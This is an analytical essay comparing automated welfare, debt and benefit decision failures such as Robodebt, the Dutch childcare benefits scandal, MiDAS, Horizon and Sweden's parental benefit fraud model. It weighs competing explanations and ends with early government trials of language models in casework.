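One experienced clerk could have found in a morning that most of the accusations made by Robodebt and MiDAS were wrong. Cutting hundreds of jobs made errors more likely and complaints harder to deal with, but it can't explain why nobody at the top learned this. A shortage of skill is a much better explanation for failures in systems that are usually right.

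### Better data in Estonia

Estonia has made checking less necessary by improving the data that agencies share. Every resident has a personal code that all agencies use, and companies have codes too, so software can identify an employer even when its name is spelled differently in different records. Since 2001 agencies have exchanged data through a system called X-Road. An agency that needs a fact requests it from the database that holds it, and the system records the request.

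Employers in Estonia report each worker's pay to the tax authority every month. Since July 2014 they have also had to enter the start and end dates of each job in a register. A program comparing benefits with wages can therefore use records showing that someone worked from January to June, whereas Robodebt's software often had no such dates.

Australia now has similar data. From 2018 employers began to report pay to the tax office each payday, and since December 2020 the benefits agency has used those reports to help claimants declare their income. If the government had waited a few years for this data, it could have run a version of Robodebt on recent earnings with far fewer errors.

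Shared data has its own risk, because one mistake can reach every agency that relies on it. In August 2017 researchers told Estonia, a country of 1.3 million people, that the chips in about 750,000 of its identity cards had a security flaw. That November the government suspended the cards' digital certificates until their owners updated them. It later settled its disputes with the manufacturer for €2.2 million. No one is known to have exploited the flaw.

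Estonia also had advantages that older states can't copy. It built most of its administration after independence in 1991, with few old systems to connect and a small population to register.

### Denmark's digital-ready laws

Denmark has tried to fix the problem by writing laws that software can apply. Since July 2018 ministries have had to assess whether each new bill is "digital-ready". Under the principles, bills should have simple rules, objective criteria and terms that mean the same thing across agencies, and should reuse data the state already holds. A unit in the digital agency reviews bills early. If a draft offered a grant to people in "serious financial difficulty", the reviewers would probably suggest an income limit, which a program can check against the country's monthly income register.

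This brings lawyers and programmers together before parliament votes, in line with the argument about skill. It should reduce mistakes in turning law into code, but partly by removing discretion, so somebody just above the income limit with an unusual problem may have no official to persuade.

A disastrous rule can also be easy to program. The Dutch all-or-nothing rule on childcare benefits, for example, would have taken a few lines of code.

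Denmark made its reform partly because a debt-collection system called EFI had failed. The state had taken over public debt collection from local councils in 2005 and planned one system for unpaid taxes, fines, fees and many other kinds of debt. Each kind had its own rules on interest, time limits and the order of repayment. EFI went live in 2013, years late, after the tax administration had already cut its collection staff in expectation of the savings.

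The government's lawyers examined EFI in 2015 and found that it could break the law, for instance by collecting expired debts. The tax minister switched it off that September. Some people had paid money they no longer owed, but the treasury probably lost the most, because without a working system the state couldn't collect much of what people did owe. Unpaid debts to public authorities later passed 100 billion kroner.

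Denmark built EFI badly but stopped it after two years, whereas Robodebt's online system ran for more than three. The Danish minister acted on legal advice that his Australian counterparts either didn't receive or didn't ask for.

### Skilled governments that failed

Technical ability does not seem to have prevented disasters, since some happened in countries that are good at digital government. The United Nations ranks countries on digital government every two years. In 2016, when Robodebt went fully online and the Post Office was still defending Horizon, Britain came first and Australia second. The Netherlands was seventh, Denmark ninth, Estonia thirteenth and Germany fifteenth.

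The ranking mostly measures online services, internet access and education, so it is a poor guide to whether an agency can test an algorithm. But it does weaken the idea that disasters happen because governments are behind in technology. Governments that are good at digital services automate more, and they can send 20,000 letters a week, while a less capable state would lack the addresses to do so.

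Robodebt is also a problem for the argument about contracts. The department built most of the scheme itself and could have changed the code at any time. It did not bring in the digital agency, the tax office or its own lawyers. This suggests that the government had the necessary knowledge but left the people who had it out of the project, which a different contract wouldn't have changed.

Contracts therefore mattered most for Horizon and for home care in Arkansas, where an outside firm held the information needed to find a mistake. Staff skill mattered for the slow replacement of Horizon and MiDAS, and perhaps for Estonia's and Denmark's better data. Neither seems to have been the main cause in the Netherlands.

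### Skill without the power to object

Several of these governments employed people who understood both the law and the system and warned their superiors about the problems. In early 2017 Colleen Taylor, an experienced compliance officer in Australia, wrote to the head of her department to explain that the new process skipped checks she and her colleagues used to make. The department kept sending debt letters. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer in the Dutch benefits office, advised that the office had treated a group of families unlawfully and should compensate them. Her superiors set the memo aside, and parliament didn't see it until 2020. In 2024 Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensating the families.

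In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) define a state's ability to govern its digital systems as including the practical power to contest a system and enforce changes, as well as to understand and inspect it. They also warn that a regulator may have formal authority over a system but be unable to verify how it works. They argue from theory and don't compare cases, but Taylor and Palmen show the opposite situation, in which officials could verify the problem but had no authority to act on it.

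Letting staff overrule the software isn't enough either. Charette describes a system the US Department of Veterans Affairs used to rate disabilities. It gave noticeably higher ratings than human assessors would have, yet staff overrode only 2 percent of 1.4 million ratings. Polish job centre staff changed even fewer of their system's profiles.

An agency's review process can discourage examiners from disagreeing with the computer. CSG advised Michigan to use a safer plan, which the agency rejected. Even under that plan, examiners could have accepted the computer's fraud finding on their own but would have needed a manager's approval to reject it.

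## The doubt that some governments avoided disaster at all

The explanations so far all assume that some governments avoided a disaster, which a sceptic would dispute. Australians know how Robodebt worked because courts, a Senate inquiry and a Royal Commission investigated it. A country with no known disaster may have had one that nobody investigated. The sceptic would add that some countries avoided disaster only because they automated less, or later.

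The claim about automating less may be true of Germany, which missed its legal deadline to put government services online by the end of 2022. It is wrong about Finland and Sweden, whose agencies make many millions of automated decisions a year. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, automated its first benefit under its present approach in 2005, a decade before the Australian cabinet approved Robodebt.

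The claim about exposure is more serious, because several countries with good reputations turn out to have harmed people without much notice.

### A Swedish fraud model

Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, began using machine learning in about 2013 to score applicants for temporary parental benefit, which pays parents who stay home from work to look after a sick child. The highest-scoring applicants went automatically to its fraud control department, which assumed criminal intent from the start, according to Amnesty International. Investigators there could look through a parent's social media accounts, get data from banks and schools, and interview neighbours.

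In 2018 the inspectorate that supervises the agency reported that the model, as designed, did not treat people equally. The agency rejected the finding, questioned whether the inspectorate had used "accepted ways of testing equal treatment", and kept the model. In 2020 the agency's own data protection officer questioned whether the system was legal, according to Lighthouse Reports (2024), a newsroom that investigated the model with the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet.

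The journalists spent three years asking the agency for information and got almost nothing. They once requested figures that the agency had already printed in its annual reports, and it replied that these were confidential. But the inspectorate still had the data behind its 2018 report and released the file that the agency had refused to hand over.

The file covered 6,129 parents whom the agency had investigated in 2017, and recorded whether investigators found a mistake in each claim. The model had picked 5,082 of them and the agency had chosen the other 1,047 at random. The random group matters most, because it shows how often each kind of parent really makes mistakes. The journalists then tested the model against six statistical definitions of fairness. The main results, as Lighthouse Reports gives them, compare each group with its opposite:

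| Group | Chance of selection | Chance of selection for people who made no mistake | Share of selections that found a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 1.5 times men's | 1.7 times | 0.93 times |
| People with a foreign background | 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 1.20 times |
| People without a degree | 3.3 times | Over 3 times | 1.19 times |
| People earning below the median | 3 times | Over 3 times | 1.09 times |

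The last two columns are compatible because a model can be more accurate for one group and still send more innocent people from it to investigators. Suppose it selects 250 people from one group and 100 from another of the same size, and investigators find mistakes in 60 percent of the first group's cases and 50 percent of the second's. The model is more accurate for the first group, but it has sent 100 innocent people from that group to investigators, compared with 50 from the second. Agencies tend to prefer measuring accuracy, and civil rights groups tend to prefer counting the innocent people investigated.

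The result for women is hard to defend, because women in the random group made no more mistakes than men and the model was slightly less accurate for them.

After the 2018 report, the agency wrote its own fairness test, which the 2017 data would have passed. A group fails the first step only if its share of the selected people is at least double or at most half its share of the random sample, or differs from it by more than 30 percentage points. Because men made up 44 percent of the random sample, the model could have picked about 3.5 women for every man without failing.

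The journalists never saw the model, and their data were seven years old when they published. The agency didn't dispute their analysis. It argued that being investigated is no disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. But parents waited for their money during investigations, and some couldn't pay for essentials.

### Was it a hidden disaster?

Judged only by the number of innocent parents affected each month, Sweden was close to the Netherlands. The Dutch tax office wronged roughly 240 parents a month over about 14 years. The Swedish model selected about 420 parents a month in 2017. If half of them had made no mistake, it sent about 210 innocent parents a month to investigators. The Swedish agency used such scoring for about 12 years.

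After being flagged, a Dutch parent with a gap in her paperwork could owe a whole year's benefit, while a Swedish parent whom the investigator cleared got the money late. I find this difference a convincing reason to keep Sweden off the list of disasters, but only if investigators cleared the right people. The agency told reporters that anyone entitled to the benefit would receive it, flagged or not, and no outsider has been able to check.

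The criminal cases give some reason for doubt. In 2022 the agency investigated 5,520 suspected frauds in this benefit and referred 1,686 to the police. The following year prosecutors reported the outcomes of 1,054 cases, of which 24 percent ended in a conviction (166) or a plea bargain (83). Some of the other cases were probably frauds that prosecutors could not prove.

The agency also overstated how much it knew about fraud. Its estimate of 800 million kronor a year came from a random sample in which 20.2 percent of applications included at least one wrongly paid day. The agency counted every application with two or more such days as fraud, without asking whether the parent had meant to cheat. Nearly a quarter of the faulty applications were fraudulent by that rule, but the share would have been just over 6 percent with a threshold of four days.

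The data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025 with a letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, that mentions the Lighthouse article. The agency stopped using the model that summer. IMY closed the case in November without deciding whether the model had been lawful, according to its *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025). In Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, a spokesperson said the agency had stopped using the model because it wanted to check it against the EU's AI Act and now gets data on absences directly from employers. There was no count of the people the model had wrongly picked out.

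Försäkringskassan still uses risk scoring. Its *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete* (2026) describes a sickness benefit profile that identifies people whose employers reported paying them for the same days as the benefit. Such overlaps are better evidence than a resemblance to past offenders. A pilot project concentrates on the 8 percent of people who, by the agency's analysis, account for 80 percent of deliberate wrong payments. The government has also told the agency to develop its sickness benefit profiles and report by 2 November 2026 (Försäkringskassan, 2026).

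### Gothenburg's schools

Gothenburg, Sweden, first used an algorithm to allocate school places in spring 2020. Charlotta Kronblad, a researcher whose son was assigned an unexpected school, describes the case in *Algorithmic Rule* (2025), edited by Vinge and Fjaestad. A river divides the city, but the software measured distances in a straight line instead of along streets and bridges. It therefore treated schools on the far bank as close, and hundreds of children got places there, some with journeys of an hour. Each misplaced child also took a place from another child, so the errors spread across the city.

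The school authority offered new places to 450 children whom it had sent more than eight kilometres from home, in breach of the city's own rule. Several hundred others stayed at the schools the algorithm had assigned them until they finished lower secondary school. The city's auditors reported a year later that head teachers and the software's developers had warned the authority about the distances. Officials had made only a few spot checks before publishing the results, and the person who formally made the decisions had never seen them.

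Kronblad sued the city and asked the court to rule on the code rather than on her son's place, because only a ruling on the code could help every child. Swedish municipalities had no legal power to automate decisions until July 2022, so the case should have been strong. The city replied, without offering evidence, that the software merely supported its staff. The court held that Kronblad had to disprove this, although the city had never let her see the algorithm. A higher court refused her appeal, and so did the Supreme Administrative Court, even after she sent it the auditors' report.

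This is the same problem that Robodebt recipients and sub-postmasters faced, and it arose in Sweden despite one of the world's oldest freedom of information laws. The stakes were lower. If 300 children each lost an hour a day for three school years, they lost about 160,000 hours between them, which is a real harm but less serious than bankruptcy. Kronblad writes that thousands of children were initially given the wrong school. If that count is right and a wrong school is a serious harm, Gothenburg had a small disaster.

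### Waiting for complaints

Agencies that wait for complaints will miss most errors of this kind. *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026), a report by Sweden's national auditor, Riksrevisionen, examined how seven agencies, including the tax, police, customs and social insurance authorities, guard against ethnic discrimination in their decisions. The agencies rarely looked for discrimination unless somebody complained. They could name two proven cases from 2015 to 2025 when the auditors asked.

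In a 2024 survey, however, about 3 percent of people aged 16 or over said they had experienced discrimination in contact with a public body in the past year, most often because of their ethnicity. That is roughly 260,000 people. These reports don't prove discrimination, and the survey covered the whole public sector, but two cases in eleven years is still implausibly low.

Comparing outcomes across groups works better because it can reveal patterns that no single person could see. One study that the auditors cite found that when a suspect's mother came from Africa or south-west Asia, Swedish police closed about 30 percent of drug cases on the ground that no crime had occurred, compared with about 15 percent when she came from a Nordic country. The method can also clear an agency. A study that used invented cases to test the checks on job seekers found no difference between groups.

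### Denmark and France

Udbetaling Danmark, which pays most Danish benefits, uses algorithms to pick people for fraud checks. Amnesty International studied the algorithms between May 2022 and April 2024, according to its researchers' article for GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Amnesty concluded that the system amounted to mass surveillance and risked discriminating against disabled people, migrants and refugees. The agency rejected Amnesty's view that its methods probably fell under the EU's ban on social scoring, and it refused full access to the code and data. NNIT, a contractor, cited confidentiality. Amnesty therefore couldn't count how many people, if any, the system had harmed.

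France's family benefits fund, CNAF, scores about half the population, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Suspicion Machines*. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, obtained older versions of the scoring code and published them in 2023. Low income, unemployment and an address in a poor neighbourhood each raised the score. The fund says it is looking for mistakes, and that these are more common when benefits depend on incomes that change often. In October 2024, Amnesty, La Quadrature du Net and 13 other groups asked France's highest administrative court to stop the scoring.

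### Why the list of scandals misleads

A clean record is good evidence that a country avoided disaster only if its press, courts and inquiries would probably have exposed one. Suppose a country had two disasters, each with an independent 30 percent chance of coming to light within ten years. The chance that both stayed hidden is 49 percent. If each had an 80 percent chance of coming to light, the chance that both stayed hidden would be only 4 percent.

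Openness within a country matters too, because critics have more to publish about an agency that releases its code. Lighthouse Reports (2023) describes using information laws and the courts to get the technical details of welfare scoring systems in nine countries. Dutch and French authorities released code that reporters could run, while Sweden's agency was by far the least open. In Britain, the welfare department's own test of a fraud model in February 2024 found significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The public knows about them because the Public Law Project, a legal charity, asked for the document.

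A second problem affects any study that begins with scandals, including a comparison of the four disasters here. In Australia, the Netherlands and the Post Office, somebody inside or close to the organisation knew of a problem and the leadership carried on. These cases alone can't show that ignored warnings cause disasters. Nobody has counted how often managers also ignored warnings about harmless systems, because Royal Commissions don't investigate systems that worked. If 90 of every 100 harmless systems also had a worried engineer whom managers ignored, we could learn very little from the warnings.

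### What still differs

The sceptic's argument is weaker for very large failures. Suppose one wronged person in 10,000 finds a journalist or lawyer who takes up the case. Robodebt's 433,000 victims would produce about 43 such people, and the failure would be almost impossible to hide. With 10,000 victims, as in the Horizon case, the chance of at least one is 63 percent, and with 500 it is 5 percent. The rate is invented, and victims must suspect an error before they seek help. Still, a failure as large as Robodebt in Sweden or Denmark would probably have come out by now, while a dozen failures the size of Gothenburg's might not have.

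Where people have documented the errors, the cases also differ in ways that exposure alone can't explain:

| Case | How long it lasted | Harm to a wronged person | Correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robodebt | 52 months | Average claim of about A$4,100 | Refunds and two settlements |
| Dutch childcare benefits | About 14 years | A whole year's benefit, often several times | At least €30,000 each |
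| Swedish parental benefit model | About 12 years | Investigation and late payment | None known |
| Gothenburg schools | Three school years | Wrong school, often far away | New places offered to 450 children |
| British child benefit checks | About three months | About £173 for a family with two children | Arrears paid |

The disasters differ from the other cases most clearly in how severe the harm was. Countries without scandals didn't necessarily stop faulty systems sooner, since Sweden's model ran for about seven years after the inspectorate's finding. If anything, countries with scandals did more to correct the harm, because scandals lead to compensation, unlike quiet cancellations. Severe harm can happen in a Nordic welfare state too, as when Norway wrongly jailed people over benefits, though officials made those decisions.

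Harm was milder in Sweden partly because Försäkringskassan's automated process sends a case to an official when it lacks information or the claim doesn't meet the programmed conditions. When Robodebt lacked income information, its software used average income instead and sent a bill. Weak press scrutiny can't explain this difference in design.

### Data that would settle it

Governments could resolve most of this doubt by rechecking random samples of their decisions and publishing the results. A sample of 1,047, the number Försäkringskassan checked at random in 2017, would measure an error rate of 1 percent to within about 0.6 percentage points.

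Försäkringskassan already had some of the data. Its report on wrong payments of the parental benefit (Försäkringskassan, 2018) covers both targeted and random checks, but such checks normally look for people who got too much. A random check of refusals, debts and fraud findings is also needed to see how many people got too little or were falsely accused.

Appeal statistics would help less than random checks. If 1,000 people out of 100,000 appeal and 600 win, the error rate could be anywhere between 0.6 percent and nearly 100 percent, depending on why the others did not appeal. An agency would need to publish how many decisions it made, how many were challenged and how many it changed, alongside the results of the random checks.

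The United States has come closest to this. For decades the federal government has required states to reinvestigate random samples of unemployment benefit payments, and later of refusals too. Michigan took part while MiDAS was producing false accusations. The programme didn't stop them, probably because its designers meant it to test payments and refusals, not fraud findings about old claims.

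## Testing the explanations against each other

Every explanation fits at least one of the four disasters. To choose between explanations, we need cases where they predict different outcomes. Four disasters and a handful of near misses are too few for much statistical analysis, but simple comparisons can still rule some explanations out.

Suppose several guests fall ill after a wedding and we suspect the fish. If some of the sick guests ate none, people can fall ill without it. If many healthy guests ate plenty, eating it isn't enough to cause the illness. The best evidence against the fish would be two guests who ate the same meal, except that one also had the fish and only that guest fell ill. The philosopher John Stuart Mill set out versions of these tests in 1843.

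Jennings and Lodge applied some of this logic to 23 failed government projects. They scored how much each of their four causes had contributed to each failure, on a scale from 0 to 1. Failures happened in much the same way under different constitutions, which counts against blaming one country's constitution. The concert halls in Sydney and Hamburg, for example, both ran over budget after politicians became excited about unusual designs.

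### Averaging by hand in Australia

Robodebt comes closest to a controlled experiment, because the department changed its rules on evidence a year before it automated the checks. According to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, a report by the acting ombudsman (Glenn 2017), the guidelines for the old manual checks allowed an officer to average a person's annual income only after trying "every possible means" of finding the actual amounts.

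From 1 July 2015, officers stopped asking employers for details. If a recipient didn't reply or sent incomplete information, the officer averaged the tax figure by hand. The department selected 100,000 discrepancies for this manual process before automating it.

| | Until mid-2015 | July 2015 to mid-2016 | From September 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who calculated the debt | An officer | An officer | Software |
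| What happened without pay details from the recipient | The officer asked the employer and averaged only as a last resort | The officer averaged | The software averaged |
| Reviews | About 20,000 a year | 100,000 | 783,000 planned for 2016–17 |

The officers who averaged by hand in 2015 produced debts with the same legal defect as the software's. Automation then increased the planned number of reviews almost eightfold. It also removed the conversation that everyone who responded in 2015 had with an officer, who could listen and enter the right figures. That conversation gave only limited protection, since half of the people who got in touch during the 2015 pilot still agreed to use the tax data.

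This pair fits the political explanation better than the view that keeping decisions with officials prevents disasters. The Social Security Act and the tax data stayed the same between June and July 2015, and the main change was a budget measure that required far more debts per hour of staff time.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The 100,000 cases were generally more suspicious than those the software handled later, so the error rates may have differed. The sources also disagree about how often the old checks found no debt. Glenn reported about 20 percent, both before and after the change, while the Senate evidence suggests about three-quarters for the old checks. Because the Royal Commission found that the departments had misled his office, his account of the procedures is more reliable than his view that the debts were accurate.

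An older Australian error shows that mass unlawful debts don't require political pressure. Until December 2020, people on benefits reported their earnings for each benefit fortnight, which often didn't match the fortnight their employer paid them for. When officials reviewed these cases, they sometimes spread one pay packet over several benefit fortnights, which the law didn't allow. In *Miscalculation*, Klapdor cites the government's estimate that this could affect 5.3 million debts held by 2.9 million people. The practice goes back to at least 1991, and officials can't say when or why it began.

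The 5.3 million debts averaged about 15,000 a month over 30 years, the same pace as Robodebt. The agencies noticed the problem only after questions at a Senate hearing in October 2020 and several tribunal rulings in early 2021. The typical harm was much smaller than under Robodebt, although the method also affected some criminal prosecutions. In Klapdor's example, it creates a false overpayment of A$62.70 over four weeks. People can now claim up to A$600 for each eligible debt (Lye, 2026, *Public statement income apportionment following High Court decision*).

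Klapdor doesn't establish how many of these debts officials calculated by hand, but the case shows that an agency can get the law wrong for decades, even without a known savings target and while tribunals are reviewing individual debts.

### Two Dutch risk models

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications for officials to examine more closely. The city designed it with the childcare benefits scandal in mind. It left out nationality and gender, tested for bias, and consulted a council of welfare recipients, which opposed the project. Journalists who got access to the model reported on the project in 2025.

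The first version wrongly flagged people with a non-Western background more often than others. The developers adjusted the training data and tried the model on about 1,600 real applications in 2023. This time it wrongly flagged more Dutch citizens and more women instead. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, so the city dropped it.

The tax office's model and Smart Check did similar jobs in the same country, and both initially treated foreigners worse. Amsterdam measured this before relying on Smart Check, which supports scrutiny as an explanation. But its officials had just seen a government resign over such a system, so the comparison doesn't show whether the city would have been as careful in 2013.

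The consequences of a flag also differed. A parent flagged by the tax office could lose a year's benefit over a small gap in her paperwork. A welfare applicant flagged by Smart Check would have faced a closer look from an official. If Amsterdam had skipped the tests, Smart Check would probably have led to thousands of unfair investigations, as Sweden's parental benefit model did. Those investigations would have done harm, but probably not on the scale of the childcare scandal.

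### Finland and Sweden

Finland and Sweden are rich neighbours with a shared administrative tradition, and they make millions of automated decisions a year. Finnish law now sets strict conditions for those decisions, while Sweden's general law permits them in a single sentence. If legal limits explained which governments avoided disasters, Sweden should have done worse than Finland.

Sweden's known failures are larger than Finland's and include the employment service's wrong sanctions and the Gothenburg school places. Finland's legal conditions on automated decisions can't explain the difference, because they date from 2023, after those failures. Between July 2018 and May 2023, Sweden had a general statute permitting automated decisions by state agencies and Finland had none.

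Two other facts weaken the legal explanation. Gothenburg used its algorithm when municipalities had no power to automate decisions, so stricter legal wording might not have stopped it. Finland's legal conditions wouldn't cover a model that only chooses whom to investigate.

Some of the gap may exist because Swedish auditors and reporters have published more about faulty systems. But neither country has a known disaster, and in both, the large benefit and tax systems send unusual cases to an official.

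### Michigan and other American states

At the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, fraud findings that involved staff were wrong about half as often as those the agency's software made alone. The staff cases also included contact with the claimant, according to the agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), yet the agency still wrongly accused nearly 14,000 people in those cases.

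Massachusetts, California and Florida also replaced their unemployment systems in 2013, and all three became known for late payments. The constitutional guarantee of due process covered all four states, so it can't explain why only Michigan became known for mass false accusations. Michigan stood out for its fourfold penalty, much of which went to the agency's own administration fund, and for treating a missing reply as fraud.

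This comparison only weakly supports the explanation based on money, because Michigan is the only state known to have rechecked its fraud findings from those years, which it did after claimants sued. Florida or Massachusetts could have had a smaller version of the problem that no one measured.

California provides a better, later test. At the end of 2020, during a wave of pandemic benefit fraud, its unemployment agency stopped payments on about 1.1 million claims that a contractor's software had flagged. The state legislature's fiscal analysts later reported that about 600,000 of them, or 55 percent, were legitimate. The agency wrongly stopped payments to many more people than Michigan accused, and some had no other income. But it asked them to confirm their identities and didn't add a fraud penalty. Legislators intervened quickly because their constituents were calling.

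California's claimants noticed at once because their payments stopped, as British parents did in 2025, whereas many of Michigan's no longer checked their accounts.

### The causes side by side

The table compares the four disasters with four systems that didn't become disasters. "Burden on the person" means someone had to disprove a claim or lose money. This burden recurs in the cases, though it isn't one of the main explanations.

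| Case | Disaster | Weak legal limits on automation | Weak outside scrutiny | Pressure to save or punish | Weak control of the software | Burden on the person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robodebt | Yes | Present | Present | Present | Absent | Present |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Yes | Present | Present | Present | Unclear | Present |
| MiDAS | Yes | Present | Present | Unclear | Absent | Present |
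| Horizon | Yes | Present | Present | Absent | Present | Present |
| Finnish tax computers | No | Unclear | Present | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Swedish parental benefit model | No | Present | Present | Unclear | Absent | Unclear |
| British child benefit checks | No | Unclear | Absent | Present | Absent | Present |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | No | Present | Absent | Unclear | Absent | Absent |

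Several marks are judgement calls:

- Scrutiny is partly circular. A disaster must go uncorrected for at least a year, so outside scrutiny will always look weak in one.
- MiDAS is "unclear" on pressure because the agency gained from penalties, but nobody has found a target for them.
- Horizon is "absent" on pressure because no minister had promised savings. If the Post Office's wish to recover its own money counts, the mark becomes "present", and pressure could then have played a part in every disaster.
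- The Dutch tax office ran its own risk model, but its officials didn't know why a family had a high score.
- The Finnish tax computers had legal limits that the agency didn't follow.
- Swedish parents waited for their money during investigations, and outsiders can't check how much they had to prove.

Weak control of the software clearly applies only to Horizon, so it can't be the general cause. Weak legal limits were present in every disaster, but also in two systems that avoided one. Pressure to save money was present in the British child benefit checks, which officials corrected within about three months.

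A combination of two factors fits the cases most closely. All four disasters put the burden of proof on the person and had weak outside scrutiny, and none of the other systems clearly had both. This makes sense, because a bad match becomes a debt when the person has to disprove it, and weak scrutiny lets the debts continue.

We shouldn't put too much weight on a match across so few cases. If a feature appears in half of all systems, it will appear in all four disasters by luck one time in 16. If we try five such unrelated features, the chance that at least one matches by luck is about 28 percent. We also drew the combination from these same cases, so it needs testing on others. California's fraud screening slightly supports it, since the burden was on claimants there too, but legislators reacted fast.

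### A failure of control

Some researchers reject the search for one main cause. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, 2025) analyzes the Dutch scandal with methods from system safety, a branch of engineering that studies accidents in complex systems. In this approach, an accident can happen even when every part works as designed, if nothing keeps the system as a whole within safe limits.

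Their method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, starts with a loss to prevent. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) explains it with a city that uses software to decide who gets welfare, where the loss is a wrongful refusal. The analysts then do the following:

1. They map who controls what, including managers, caseworkers, the software and the channels for appeal, and what information each gets back.
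2. They look for unsafe actions, including failures to act. A caseworker might not question a wrong score, for example.
3. They ask what would make that action likely and harmful, such as software that nobody can interpret, staff who trust it too much, and an error in the model.
4. They turn each hazard into a constraint on how the system must behave.

One of the Dutch hazards was a feedback loop. The tax office kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Once a person was listed, a risk model flagged any new signal about them and sent it to a caseworker. Until 2019 the office also used the list to train and test its risk models, so old suspicions shaped new ones. People stayed on the list for 4.8 years on average.

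Suppose 1,000 listed families and 1,000 unlisted families are equally careful, and 10 percent of each group have a gap in their paperwork each year. Officials check every listed family every year but only one in 20 of the others. After 4.8 years they will have found about 480 gaps in the listed group and 24 in the unlisted group. A model trained on those results would wrongly treat the listed families as 20 times as risky.

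Another hazard was a box labelled "1x1" in the case files. Caseworkers ticked it to show that a person needed further assessment, but staff at the debt collection centre thought it meant proven fraud, so they refused those people a repayment plan adjusted to their circumstances. The software recorded the tick correctly and the collectors followed the rule as they understood it, so testing either alone would have found nothing wrong.

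A good argument for this method is that none of the main explanations would have led anyone to the "1x1" box. But the paper is short, covers only one disaster and doesn't compare it with a safe system. It shows how harm could arise, but not how many families each hazard affected. A sceptic could also object that an account in which every factor contributes will fit any disaster.

That objection is weaker when analysts name a specific missing control that others can look for elsewhere. In *Controlling the Point of Emergence*, Enbergs (2024) suggests writing down the assumptions that make a system safe and checking them while it runs. Robodebt's assumption that people earned the same amount every fortnight would have failed such a check on the first day. Enbergs tried out the proposals in a workshop, but nobody has yet shown that they reduce harm in a working agency.

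### Rules without a watchdog

The cases don't settle whether rules work without independent enforcement. Finland's tax administration, Gothenburg and Robodebt's designers all went ahead without the legal authority they needed, and stopped or changed course only after somebody challenged them. But rules worked by themselves for Finland's immigration permits, because the government had to ask parliament for permission and the request brought the plan to the constitutional committee's attention.

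The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended both a consistent legal framework for automation, including the publication of business rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine, and a body with the power to monitor and audit the systems. If a government could adopt only one, the auditor looks like the better choice. The Netherlands Court of Audit had to write its own standards and still found serious faults, while unenforced laws in Finland and Australia had little effect for years.

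### Checks before and after launch

Checks before launch can prevent all the harm, as in Amsterdam, but only if the people who read the results are willing to stop the project. Robodebt also had a pilot, and according to Glenn, only 2 percent of the people in it appealed, which was below the normal rate and must have looked reassuring. Reviewers had decided eight of those appeals and had changed or overturned the department's decision in seven. Most of the errors were slight, but nobody seems to have asked how many people with similar errors hadn't appealed.

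Checks after launch can catch faults that no pilot would reveal, such as software that nobody updates when the law changes. These checks often depend on victims coming forward. Michigan Public (2015) reported in July that Steve Gray, who ran a legal project for unemployed people, was seeing "case after case" of honest claimants accused of fraud. One man had spent US$2,000 set aside for taxes on a lawyer to clear his name. Michigan's unemployment agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone the following month. The state's Auditor General did not publish a critical report until April 2016, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

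Early checks matter most when a wrong decision is expensive or hard for the victim to notice. A government can rely more on correcting errors later when people notice them immediately and can easily reverse them.

### Skill and the power to refuse

Robodebt's critics inside the department knew how to stop individual errors but weren't allowed to. In January 2017 a Centrelink worker told a journalist that the system produced wrong debts. A summary of the complaint, in extracts published by Self Employed Australia, included the claim that officers were "not allowed to check" automated results against evidence the person or employer had already supplied. The minister dictated a reply to the journalist within 15 minutes, but it didn't address the wrong debts.

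More training would therefore have done little to prevent Robodebt. It might have helped more in Arkansas, where nobody had the job of testing the home care software.

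## What the record implies for more capable AI in government

Most of the software in these cases was simple. Anyone who knew the method could have reproduced a Robodebt debt with a calculator. Governments now also use language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can read a case file or draft a decision letter. They are also starting to use AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Some safeguards that would have stopped the earlier disasters would also work on these systems, but others depend on the software being easy to read.

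### Language models in casework

Outsiders can't count the automated systems that governments use. In October 2025 Australia's information regulator, the OAIC, checked the websites of 23 agencies whose statutes let them automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so, according to the OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026). Two more were probably automating decisions without disclosing it, and the regulator couldn't tell whether the other 17 were. Most of what we know about governments' use of language models therefore comes from trials, contracts and journalists.

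The British Home Office tested two such tools on asylum cases in 2024. One summarised interview transcripts, and the other searched the department's policy on applicants' home countries. In its evaluation, published in April 2025, the department estimated that the summaries saved officials 23 minutes a case. It removed 9 percent of the summaries from the trial because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. Fewer than half of the officials who used the summary tool said it gave them the correct information.

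At those rates, an office that handled 1,000 cases would save about 380 hours and put a faulty summary in 90 files. An official can find a fault by reading the whole transcript, but that would use up the time saved. If nobody finds it, an applicant could be deported because the summary left out an arrest.

Nevada's unemployment agency hired Google in 2024 to build a system that reads the record of an appeal hearing and drafts the ruling. A human referee then edits or approves the draft. Officials hoped to cut the work from several hours to five minutes in some cases, which would leave little time for checking. Nevada's courts largely accept a referee's findings of fact, so a claimant would struggle to overturn a finding the system had invented.

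The US government began a trial in six states in January 2026 in which private companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, should pay for certain treatments. A clinician must approve each refusal. The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for quality.

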